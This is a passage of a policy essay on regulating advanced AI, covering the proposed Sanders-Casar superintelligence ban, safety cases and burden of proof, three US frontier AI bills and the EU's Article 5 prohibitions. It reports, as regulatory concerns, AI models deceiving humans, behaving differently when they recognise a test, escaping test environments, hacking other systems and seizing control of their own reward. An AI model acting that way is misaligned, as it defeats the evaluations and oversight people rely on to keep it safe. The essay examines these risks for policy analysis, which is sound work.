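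Under Steel's test, ITIF's objection has force only if the harm threshold is low, because slower growth and delayed medicines are serious losses but not on the scale of human extinction. Another objection could defeat the ban even with a very high threshold. If only the United States stops and another country builds superintelligence anyway, the same catastrophe could follow. The ban might make it more likely if the country that took the lead was less careful. Nobody has shown that this would happen, but a regulator who accepts a credible mechanism as enough evidence against AI also has to accept one against the ban.

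### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) in September 2026. It would put capabilities on a prohibited list, whereas the EU's Article 5 mainly lists uses. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

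The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, had started with a wider definition. Their one-page summary from earlier that month, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A regulator could have met that test with much weaker evidence, perhaps by showing that a system matched people at a few dozen kinds of office work.

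The bill also bans systems that have not reached superintelligence but show a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". It defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, as Del Schlangen explains in Reason, a libertarian magazine. Between them, Schlangen's article and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe these traits on the list:

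- the capacity to automate AI research and development or greatly accelerate it
- the capacity to hack into computers
- the capacity to give "uplift" in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- the capacity to deceive humans
- the capacity to modify its own functions

Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of the traits, and deployment includes use inside the company that built it. A laboratory in Europe could therefore keep a model that would be illegal to own in the United States.

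A separate part of the bill would pause work on any system whose training took 10^25 or more arithmetic operations, whatever it can do. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Neither its start nor its end would depend on a finding about danger. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts in the department empty, whether out of dislike for AI or neglect.

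#### What a prosecutor would have to prove

People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what they call the "corporate death penalty".

A prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant built, held, funded or deployed the system and that the system displayed one of the traits. The evidence for the trait would probably come from tests, including the developer's own. The prosecutor would not have to show that the system had harmed anyone or that anyone meant to misuse it. Reason points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American law, recklessness usually means knowing about a substantial and unjustifiable risk and going ahead anyway. A developer whose own tests had revealed a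 listed trait would have trouble denying that it knew. A developer that had never tested its system might have a defence, which gives companies a reason to avoid testing unless the new department does it.

The words "could lead to" matter less if the list is conclusive, because Congress would already have decided that each of the six traits could lead to superintelligence. The prosecutor would only have to prove that one of those traits is present. To add a seventh trait under the general definition, the government would need experts to testify that it could lead to superintelligence. That is a low bar, since faster chips or better training data could also lead to superintelligence. A defendant would argue that "could lead to" is too vague for a criminal law, and American courts strike down criminal laws that fail to give people fair notice.

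The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. It would probably need less evidence than a prosecutor, because American courts usually uphold an agency's factual findings if substantial evidence in the record supports them.

Naming precursors does allow regulators to prove an offence before the catastrophe happens. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 essay on banning artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually meaning AI about as capable as people), criticised proposals to ban whatever AI could lead to human extinction, because nobody could prove that offence until it was too late. The essay recommends banning measurable steps on the way, as nuclear agreements do. They set thresholds for material that inspectors can weigh, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of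 highly enriched uranium.

The bill names the steps but gives few measurements. "Greatly accelerate" could mean twice as fast or ten times. A literal reading of "a capacity to deceive humans" would cover a poker program that bluffs. The prosecutor and the defendant would each bring their own test and score for any trait that lacked them.

#### Whether the ban would catch today's models

Reason argues that the bill would outlaw systems already in use, and the best evidence comes from the sponsors. They said in their press release that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's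 help with research. The bill covers both automating research and "greatly" accelerating it, though lawyers could argue about whether a doubling meets the second test.

Schlangen's article presents the overlap between the bill's listed traits and existing models as a flaw. The sponsors may have intended it, since they cited those same abilities as reasons for the bill, and anyone who thinks the precursors are dangerous would want a ban to cover the systems that have them. The overlap still weakens the inference from a listed trait to catastrophe, because it shows that a model can have the trait and be used every day without disaster. It doesn't refute the inference, because long use doesn't prove safety. Petrol had contained lead for about fifty years before the EPA acted.

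Under the *Pfizer* standard, each listed trait would need its own support. Weapons uplift and hacking would probably pass, because testers can measure them and the route to harm is short. Measurements now support the research trait too, but the step from faster research to a system that escapes human control still depends mostly on argument. A capacity to deceive, listed without any minimum level or setting, looks closest to conjecture. An American court would not apply *Pfizer*, and Congress has more freedom than an agency to act on thin evidence. A legislator who wanted a defensible precautionary ban could still drop the weaker entries or define them more narrowly.

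#### Marcus's objection and the supporters' answer

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, wants a federal AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but he opposes the ban. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), written on the day of the announcement, he called a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI too broad and said it would guarantee that the United States fell behind. He also thought the proposal was naive about how hard it is to benchmark AI, left authoritarians room to game the rules, and concentrated on hypothetical future risks while neglecting present ones.

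The complaint about permanence is the strongest of these, because it doesn't depend on how likely catastrophe is. Only another act of Congress could undo the ban, whatever researchers learned in the meantime, and the Commission's communication would not have allowed that. Marcus preferred a rule that let developers build more powerful systems once they had shown an independent authority that they could control them. His complaint about hypothetical risks is weaker now that models can hack and do automated research.

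Supporters of the bill answer mainly by pointing to the stakes. Sanders compared AI development to racing towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator is not enough: "You hit the brakes." The comparison assumes that the cliff exists, which the two sides dispute. His better argument relies on the industry's own admissions. He told reporters that if its leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Some people inside the companies agree. Cappelletti quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, as calling an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Statements like these are expert opinion, which a regulator can use to decide what to investigate, but they don't provide an experimental link as the Danish rat research did.

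On the downsides of a ban, Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. Gardiner's condition about gains requires this argument, which would be more convincing if the precursor list covered fewer of the models that might produce those breakthroughs.

The bill addresses the risk of falling behind by requiring the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause before such an agreement exists. He replied that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a fair answer to companies that want to regulate themselves, but it doesn't address the risk from a foreign competitor. *An International Agreement to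 Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposed a treaty that its authors believed could technically hold off superintelligence if countries adopted it then. They conceded that countries did not yet have the political will to adopt it.

The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", Roll Call reported. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and thought it might win some Republican votes. A ban on this one precursor would do better on Steel's efficiency test because it would preserve more of AI's benefits. Its drafters would still have to define recursive self-improvement, which the September bill mentions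 only once and doesn't define.

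## The view that developers should prove safety first

Gary Marcus's alternative to the Sanders-Casar ban would let developers build more powerful systems once they had shown an independent authority that they could control the systems. This reverses the burden of proof, so the developer has to show that a system is safe. If the evidence falls short, the system stays off the market or never gets built. A law of this kind bans a whole class of systems and permits individual ones case by case.

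### Why the developer should carry the burden

Developers know far more about their models than anyone else does, because they hold the training records, the unreleased versions and the logs of what went wrong. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and other organisations complained to the Senate in September that AI companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. Staying silent protects a company when the regulator has to prove harm, but a company that has to prove safety gets no permit unless it supplies evidence.

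Developers can also produce the evidence more cheaply, because they already have the model, the computers and the engineers. They choose the release date, so they can wait until the tests are finished. Celeste Maloy, a Republican sponsor of one of the bills now before Congress, wants AI companies to "show they've done their homework" before large numbers of people start using their strongest models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

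A developer may also be unable to pay for the damage it causes. Suppose a company worth $50 billion plans a release that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. Any profit above that makes the release worthwhile for its shareholders. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this gap in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Lawsuits after the event can't close it, which is a reason to demand proof of safety beforehand.

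These arguments support different rules. A government could compel disclosure and make developers run tests while still carrying the burden of proof itself. The senators' correspondents asked for binding government standards and independent audits, which would be compatible with placing the burden on either the government or developers. Only the argument about losses bears directly on who should lose when the evidence is unclear, and it is much stronger for catastrophes than for harms a company could afford to compensate.

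### What drug companies have to prove

American drug law shifted the burden of proof to companies in two steps. In 1937 a company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug, but an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. When the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey doubted the evidence on thalidomide in 1960, she had to keep returning the application as incomplete to prevent it from taking effect. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects, and in 1962 Congress required the FDA to approve any new drug before it could go on sale, so an unfinished review now keeps a drug off the market.

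The FDA must refuse a drug if the tests "do not show that such drug is safe" for the use on its label. The company must also supply "substantial evidence" that the drug works, which the statute defines as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. The agency has traditionally expected two such trials, though since 1997 the law has let it accept one with confirmatory evidence. Companies usually start with laboratory and animal studies, then test the drug in a few dozen people, a few hundred, and finally as many as several thousand. They pay for this work, and the FDA's reviewers can reanalyse the data.

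Even a large trial leaves some risk unmeasured. If a side effect occurs in each patient independently with probability *p*, the chance that none of *n* patients has it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* of roughly 3/*n*. So a trial of 3,000 people with no case of liver failure can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one in 1,000. The FDA approves drugs on such evidence because it considers a drug safe when the expected benefit to patients justifies the risk, which is also how highly toxic cancer drugs get approved. The Supreme Court accepted this practice in *United States v. Rutherford* (1979).

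*Check Before Launch*, from the centrist think tank Third Way, uses medicines, cars and nuclear technology as precedents for mandatory vetting of AI. Cars are a poor precedent because American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, and the government tests some of them afterwards. Medicines are closer, but a drug application concerns a particular use in particular patients. A general-purpose model isn't limited in this way, so its developer would first have to say which uses and users the proof covers.

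### A ban until scientists and the public agree

The reversed burden can also apply before anyone builds the system. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

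Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He saw it as a requirement for adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think might cause human extinction. His description fits if a developer can realistically meet the conditions.

The statement's scientific condition is strict. In the benzene case, Justice Stevens let a regulator rely on cautious assumptions that a body of reputable scientists supported, even if others disagreed. Under the statement, that same disagreement would keep the prohibition in place. The signatories didn't specify what share of scientists makes a consensus, which disciplines count, or who would certify it. They also didn't assign anyone to produce the evidence, although developers would have the most to gain from producing it.

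Public support is a different kind of condition because it concerns consent. A superintelligence could be safe and still leave most people without work or political influence, and the statement would let the public refuse it on those grounds. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the institute published around the same time, 64% said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. A campaigning organisation commissioned that poll, and most respondents had not yet had any reason to weigh the benefits they might give up. A legislature would still need to decide whether to measure public support by a vote, a poll or its own judgment.

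### Safety cases

Engineers have a more workable format for this sort of proof, called a safety case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Operators of British nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms have to produce them. The offshore rules followed the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people. Under those rules, an operator can't run a platform until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

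The developer of the exploit-writing model from the first section now wants to offer year-long access to security firms whose identities it has checked. The model would run only on the developer's servers. The developer's main claim is that the release has less than a one in 1,000 chance of contributing to a cyberattack that costs over $1 billion. It could support this with three smaller claims.

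| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can't get access to the model | Hired intruders failed to steal it or to log in as a customer | A bribed employee |
| A customer can't use it for a serious attack | Testers posing as customers made 300 attempts, and monitors stopped them all | Attackers who split the work among several accounts |
| The model won't attack anyone on its own initiative | Records of its behaviour in long trials without instructions to attack | A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test |

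The argument connecting these claims is that an attack must come from an outsider, a customer or the model itself. A reviewer can challenge this argument as well as the evidence. If the developer had left out the third row, the case would be incomplete however strong the other two were.

As in the drug trial, the true success rate could still be about 1% after 300 failed attempts. If the developer expects a serious attempt by a vetted customer once in 20 years, this route adds at most 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 2,000, to the yearly risk, which is half of the allowance. If such attempts come once a year, the same test results leave open a yearly risk of 1%, ten times the allowance. The developer has to judge how often criminals will try, because testing the model cannot measure that.

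*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the possible arguments that an advanced AI system is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it can be trusted despite its abilities, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. Inability is the simplest argument, but it stops working as models improve. The developer in the example has to rely on control, because its tests already show that the model can write exploits.

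A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people preparing it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. A developer that wants to sell a model will also be tempted to assume that it is safe, so the method depends on a reviewer with the skill and authority to reject the case.

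### Agents that testing could not clear

In *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (*Science*, 2024), Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell think that for some systems no developer could produce adequate test evidence. They consider long-term planning agents, which are designed to prefer one plan over another because it better serves a goal over a long period. One example is an agent trained to maximise its reward far into the future through reinforcement learning, a method that gives the system a numerical reward for good results.

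Cohen and colleagues start from the fact that people can withhold an agent's reward. A capable enough agent could secure more reward by taking control of whatever delivers it and preventing anyone from interfering. Testing for this behaviour is itself dangerous if the test gives the agent a real opportunity to escape human control. If the test doesn't, a capable agent may recognise this and behave well until it has a better opportunity, so good results are weak evidence of safety. They conclude that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

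This turns the reversed burden of proof into an entry on a prohibited list. The entry would cover systems that plan towards long-term goals and are above a certain level of capability, which regulators would have to set before anyone reached it. It is narrower than a ban on superintelligence because it wouldn't cover a very capable system that didn't plan towards long-term goals.

Recent events support the first half of the dilemma. Sara Jacobs, another sponsor of Maloy's bill, cited models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". The second half relies more on theory. Training may not give an agent a stable aim of maximising reward, and an agent that has some tendency to do so may not be skilled enough to hide it in every test. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. Cohen and colleagues' reasoning is most persuasive for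 agents well beyond human ability, but it doesn't establish where below that level the ban should begin. Their category has also become harder to apply since 2024, because developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models for long tasks, and lawyers could dispute how long a "long-term" plan has to be.

### Three bills before Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter *Transformer*, compares them. Each bill would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in what they require before a model is released.

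| Bill | What is needed before release | Who evaluates the model | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Approval | Independent verification organisations | The model waits |
| SAFE AI Act | The model meets safety standards set by the government | Government evaluators inside the company | The wording of the standards decides, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |
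| Revised FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standard | Independent verification organisations | Release goes ahead unless the government blocks it |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the proposal closest to drug approval. He introduced it on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime and think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also says current practice amounts to licensing, even though the president's order of 2 June disclaimed any mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. With a statute, developers would at least know what they have to prove and to whom.

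Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Jacobs, Maloy and Don Beyer, the company would have to meet the standard, but government staff would do much of the testing, both before the company uses the model internally and before it sells it. This addresses the worry that developers will choose tests that make their models look safe. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to keep capability growth within limits and maintain human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. If they are right, an agency could impose the ban that Casar's "skinny bill" would impose by statute. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

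The original July version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act shows how a bill can require a great deal of safety work and still leave the burden of proof with the government. According to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether they were reducing catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. If the verifier thought a catastrophe was imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and a provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, Targeted News Service reported.

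If the verifier reports that it can't tell whether the exploit-writing model's safeguards would hold, the developer has not earned approval under MONITOR. The Secretary probably could not intervene under the July FRONTIER bill, because uncertainty about safeguards is not a finding of imminent catastrophe. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, praised that bill partly because the department would intervene only when a catastrophe was imminent.

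Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has proposed a similar arrangement. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that the company had shown to lawmakers. The bill would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. A company can therefore support mandatory evaluations and still want the government to bear the burden of proof when it tries to block a model.

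### Proving a negative

Nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will never cause a disaster, so a law that demands such proof amounts to a permanent ban. Justice Stevens had a similar objection to the benzene rule.

American food law shows that a strict safety rule can ban products even when their estimated risks are tiny. Under the Delaney Clause, which Congress extended to colour additives in 1960, no additive could count as safe if it caused cancer in people or animals. The FDA later tried to approve two cosmetic dyes even though they had caused cancer in animal tests, because it estimated users' lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 9 million for one dye and one in 19 billion for the other. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court held that the law allowed no exception for trivial risks. In 1996 Congress replaced the absolute rule for pesticide residues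 in food with a standard of "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result".

Defenders of a reversed burden can likewise ask developers to show that risk is acceptable. British safety law has long placed a burden of this kind on operators, and they can meet it. The Health and Safety Executive's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 as generally intolerable for a member of the public, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, an operator has to reduce the risk until any further measure would cost grossly more than it was worth.

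Someone still has to decide how much risk from AI is acceptable. Under the July FRONTIER bill, a developer's precautions would be adequate if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. That resembles drug law, but a cancer patient accepts a drug's risk in the hope of benefiting from it, while the people exposed to an AI catastrophe may gain little from the model. The test also sets no upper limit on risk, so a company that promised cures for several diseases could use it to justify a substantial chance of disaster. According to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an earlier draft would have had CAISI define acceptable risk with the White House science office, security agencies and outside experts. An optimistic developer would find it harder to argue its way past a numerical limit from a body like that, though current tests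 may not be able to show that a model meets it.

A standard of acceptable risk is easier to apply to a safety case than to the superintelligence statement. A developer can limit a release to vetted customers and prove something about that setting. But scientists might need to build systems close to superintelligence before they could agree that it was safe. If the prohibition also covers those systems, it may block the research needed to lift it. A workable prohibition would have to allow theory, smaller experiments and supervised research. Cohen and colleagues would reply that some systems should stay banned if nobody finds a safe way to study them. That reply is defensible when the risk is extinction, but much weaker for a medical model whose worst plausible failure is a wrong diagnosis.

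### Large firms and small agencies

Proving safety costs roughly the same whoever does it, so the requirement burdens smaller companies more. A $20 million safety case is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 40% for one that earns $50 million. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) was glad that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". A suspicious reader might take this as a sign that those companies expect the rules to hurt their rivals more.

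Legislators can exempt smaller companies. The July FRONTIER bill required continuous outside verification only from developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. This protects start-ups, but a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply would escape the strictest checks. Newsom made the same complaint about SB 1047. A capability threshold would target the danger better, but it would return some of the cost to small companies. Developers of open-weight models would have trouble under either threshold, because their safety case would have to cover every modification a stranger might make, and they could not withdraw the model after release.

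The agency's resources matter as much as the company's. CAISI's budget is $15 million, which Third Way considers too small for systematic assessment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on one blueprint for AI regulation and warns that a requirement to pass an assessment before release would bind developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to assess them. An understaffed reviewer will either delay every release or approve weak cases to reduce its backlog. Private verifiers could add staff, but Anthropic's draft lets developers pay them as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. A verifier that wanted to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. The institute points out that because there are only about five frontier companies, government assessors might be faster and more independent.

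### Free speech and licensing

American constitutional law may prevent Congress from shifting the burden of proof entirely to developers. Under the First Amendment, courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a system that required a state board to approve films before anyone showed them. It held that the censor must carry the burden of proving that a film is unprotected, must go to court promptly, and may hold up the film only briefly before the court rules. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which concerned a California law against selling violent video games to children, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the state bore the risk of uncertainty and that "ambiguous proof will not suffice". If those rules apply to an AI model, the developer may release it when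 the evidence is unclear.

Courts have not settled whether free-speech protections apply to AI models. A federal appeals court held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) that the government could not require a licence to publish encryption source code, partly because programmers read such code to exchange ideas. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case but never issued a new ruling. Its reasoning gives weaker support for protecting model weights, because people can't read billions of numbers as they read code. A model's output is easier to compare to speech, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, to hold that a chatbot's words were speech.

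Supporters of licensing can argue that they want to regulate what a model does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that software for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted the program's function. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a permit system for events in public parks doesn't need *Freedman*'s safeguards if officials ignore the content of the speech. Under these cases, a licence that depended on whether a model could break into computers would have a fair chance, but one that depended on whether it could persuade voters would probably fail because it would invite officials to judge the opinions in its output.

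Of the three bills, MONITOR is the most exposed to a constitutional challenge because it requires approval in advance. The July FRONTIER bill looks much safer because its orders were short-lived, its hearing was expedited and the Secretary bore the burden of proof. It also excluded publicly accessible information from its definition of catastrophic risk. It still differed from *Freedman*, since the developer had to ask for the hearing and the government did not have to go to court first. Congress could lower the constitutional risk by licensing only models that people reach through a company's servers and leaving the publication of research and code alone, but the law would then not cover open-weight models.

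## Bans based on rights, and how the European Union added to its list

A drug company can win approval by showing that its product's benefits justify the risks. Much of the European Union's prohibited list rests on the idea that some uses of AI should stay banned even if a developer could show the same. Suppose a company copies every face it can find online into a searchable database. Most of the people in the database will never hear of it or lose anything because of it. Someone who holds the rights-based view would ban it anyway, because the company has wronged all those people by making them identifiable to any stranger with a camera.

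Recital 28 of the AI Act gives a rights-based reason for the bans in Article 5. (Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, which guide courts but impose no duties.) Recital 28 calls manipulative, exploitative and social-control practices "particularly harmful and abusive" because they contradict EU values, such as human dignity, equality and the rule of law, and the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. On this reasoning, the violation is itself the harm, so a regulator doesn't have to find an injured person first.

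European courts had reasoned this way before anyone applied the idea to AI. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a law that made phone and internet companies keep records of nearly everyone's communications. It held that the record-keeping interfered with privacy whether or not anyone had been inconvenienced. Germany's Constitutional Court had gone further in 2006, when it struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that killing the innocent passengers would treat them as mere objects, and that saving lives on the ground could not justify this.

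Few rights are as absolute as dignity was in the German case. The Charter allows a law to limit most rights if the limit is proportionate, and in the phone-records case the judges struck down the law only after deciding that it was disproportionate. An advocate of a rights-based ban therefore still has to prove that the practice exists or is coming, that it interferes with a right in the way the advocate claims, and that milder rules would be inadequate.

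### What the original bans require

The eight original bans in Article 5 differ widely in how much harm they require. The ban on manipulation requires the most. It applies only if a system uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes "significant harm" or is reasonably likely to. A shopping chatbot that tricked customers into buying a €5 phone case would probably escape the ban, while one that tricked them out of their savings would not. The ban on exploiting people's age, disability or social situation has the same threshold.

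The ban on face scraping has no such threshold. A regulator only has to show that a system did untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras for a face-recognition database. The Act's recitals justify the ban on the grounds that the practice adds to a feeling of mass surveillance and can lead to gross violations of rights. When legislators adopted the ban, the American company Clearview AI had already collected billions of photographs, and several European data protection authorities had fined it.

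Most of the other entries are closer to the ban on face scraping. The bans on predicting crime from profiling alone, inferring emotions at work or school, and inferring race or political opinions from biometric data don't mention harm. The ban on social scoring applies only when the score leads to bad treatment that is disproportionate or occurs in a setting unrelated to the original behaviour. To use live face recognition, the police have to show that they need it for one of the listed purposes.

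The ban on manipulation probably has a harm threshold because manipulation is hard to tell apart from ordinary persuasion. Advertisers and politicians influence people all the time, and the threshold keeps most of them out of Article 5. Untargeted scraping is easier to recognise, which probably explains why the ban on it has no such threshold.

Some entries that don't mention harm still rest on empirical claims. For emotion recognition, the recitals cite serious doubts about its scientific basis, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. They also cite the imbalance of power between an employer and a worker. A system that read emotions accurately would remove only the first reason for the ban.

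### Whether values set a limit

"Values" is a vague word, and a critic can object that it would support a ban on almost anything. One person thinks a chatbot offends human dignity when it writes a letter of condolence, and another is grateful for the help. If an appeal to dignity is enough to justify a ban, no evidence about outcomes can overturn it. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about extinction estimates would also apply, since the state would be limiting people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

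Defenders can reply that legislatures and charters narrow the choice. The EU's Charter sets out its rights in 50 articles, so an official who proposes a new ban can be required to name the right at stake. Courts have spent years working out what many of those rights mean. An elected parliament decides which violations to ban, and judges can strike down a ban that restricts other rights too much. The recitals to the European Union's 2026 amendments follow this pattern. They list eight Charter articles that the new bans protect, including those on dignity, private life and the rights of the child. They also state that the bans interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, and explain why the interference is proportionate.

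Basing bans on rights helps make them legitimate, but it gives less guidance on where to draw the line, because the high-risk uses in Annex III threaten many of the same rights and remain legal. The Charter doesn't specify how serious a violation must be before a ban should replace safety duties. Legislators negotiated that for each use, which is how emotion recognition ended up illegal in a classroom and legal at a border. An American legislator who wanted to ban a private company's database would also find less support in the US Constitution, because the rights in it mostly restrain the government.

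### The first yearly review

The European Commission published its first review of the list, COM(2026) 234, on 20 May 2026. The Commission had missed an August 2025 deadline, according to Bertuzzi (2026), *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*. The Act contains criteria for changing Annex III but none for Article 5, so the Commission inferred criteria for Article 5 from the reasons for the original bans.

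A proposed ban must meet two conditions: the practice must undermine EU values or Charter rights in a way the list doesn't cover, and other EU law must not fully address it. The Commission also expected "substantial evidence" that the practice was especially harmful and abusive. It sought that evidence from member states, the public and a database of AI incidents.

#### Governments and the public

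Most of the member states at a meeting in May 2025 saw no need to change Article 5, and nine confirmed this in writing. They said that the bans had applied only since February 2025, that enforcement would not begin until August 2026, and that there was little data to justify a revision. This is a reasonable argument against rewriting the existing entries, but a weaker one against adding a new entry, since regulators would learn little about malware from enforcing the ban on social scoring.

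Only one of the suggested new entries came from a government, the ban on AI that makes malware, and the Commission left it for monitoring. The 2013 directive that the Commission cited in reply already makes it a crime to produce or sell a program designed mainly for breaking into computers, if the maker intends someone to use it for that. The proposed ban would have overlapped considerably with the directive because both depend on intention.

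The public consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and drew 547 responses, including 150 from companies, 93 from associations and 56 from civil society organisations. Slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed new prohibitions. The Commission reported that a significant number considered the list sufficient, but according to a footnote, it counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied. The consultation was mainly about high-risk systems, so many people may have skipped the question for lack of interest, which makes the Commission's finding poor evidence that the public was content with the list.

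Some of the proposals failed because the Commission thought the practices fell short of the threshold for a ban, given the state of the technology and the incidents on record. These included proposals to ban AI in migration management, voice clones in consumer products and invented personas that deliver political messages.

The request to ban emotion recognition in settings such as migration failed for lack of empirical evidence that the high-risk duties were not enough. Nobody could have supplied that evidence, because the duties had not started to apply. The Digital Omnibus has since postponed them to December 2027 for uses like this one, so until then neither border agencies nor campaigners can show whether the duties work.

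#### The incident database

The Commission relied mainly on the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor for evidence of harm. The monitor uses AI to collect reports from public sources, mostly the news. The Commission sorted all 3,791 incidents from 1 January 2024 to 31 May 2025 into six categories.

| Category | Approximate share | What the Commission did |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the AI Act, or covered by other EU law | Almost half | Set aside |
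| Products such as medical devices and self-driving cars (Annex I) | 10% | Set aside |
| Covered by transparency duties, such as unlabelled deepfakes (Article 50) | Not given | Set aside |
| Hypothetical risks | Not given | Excluded |
| Possibly relevant to the prohibited list (Article 5) | 20% | Examined |
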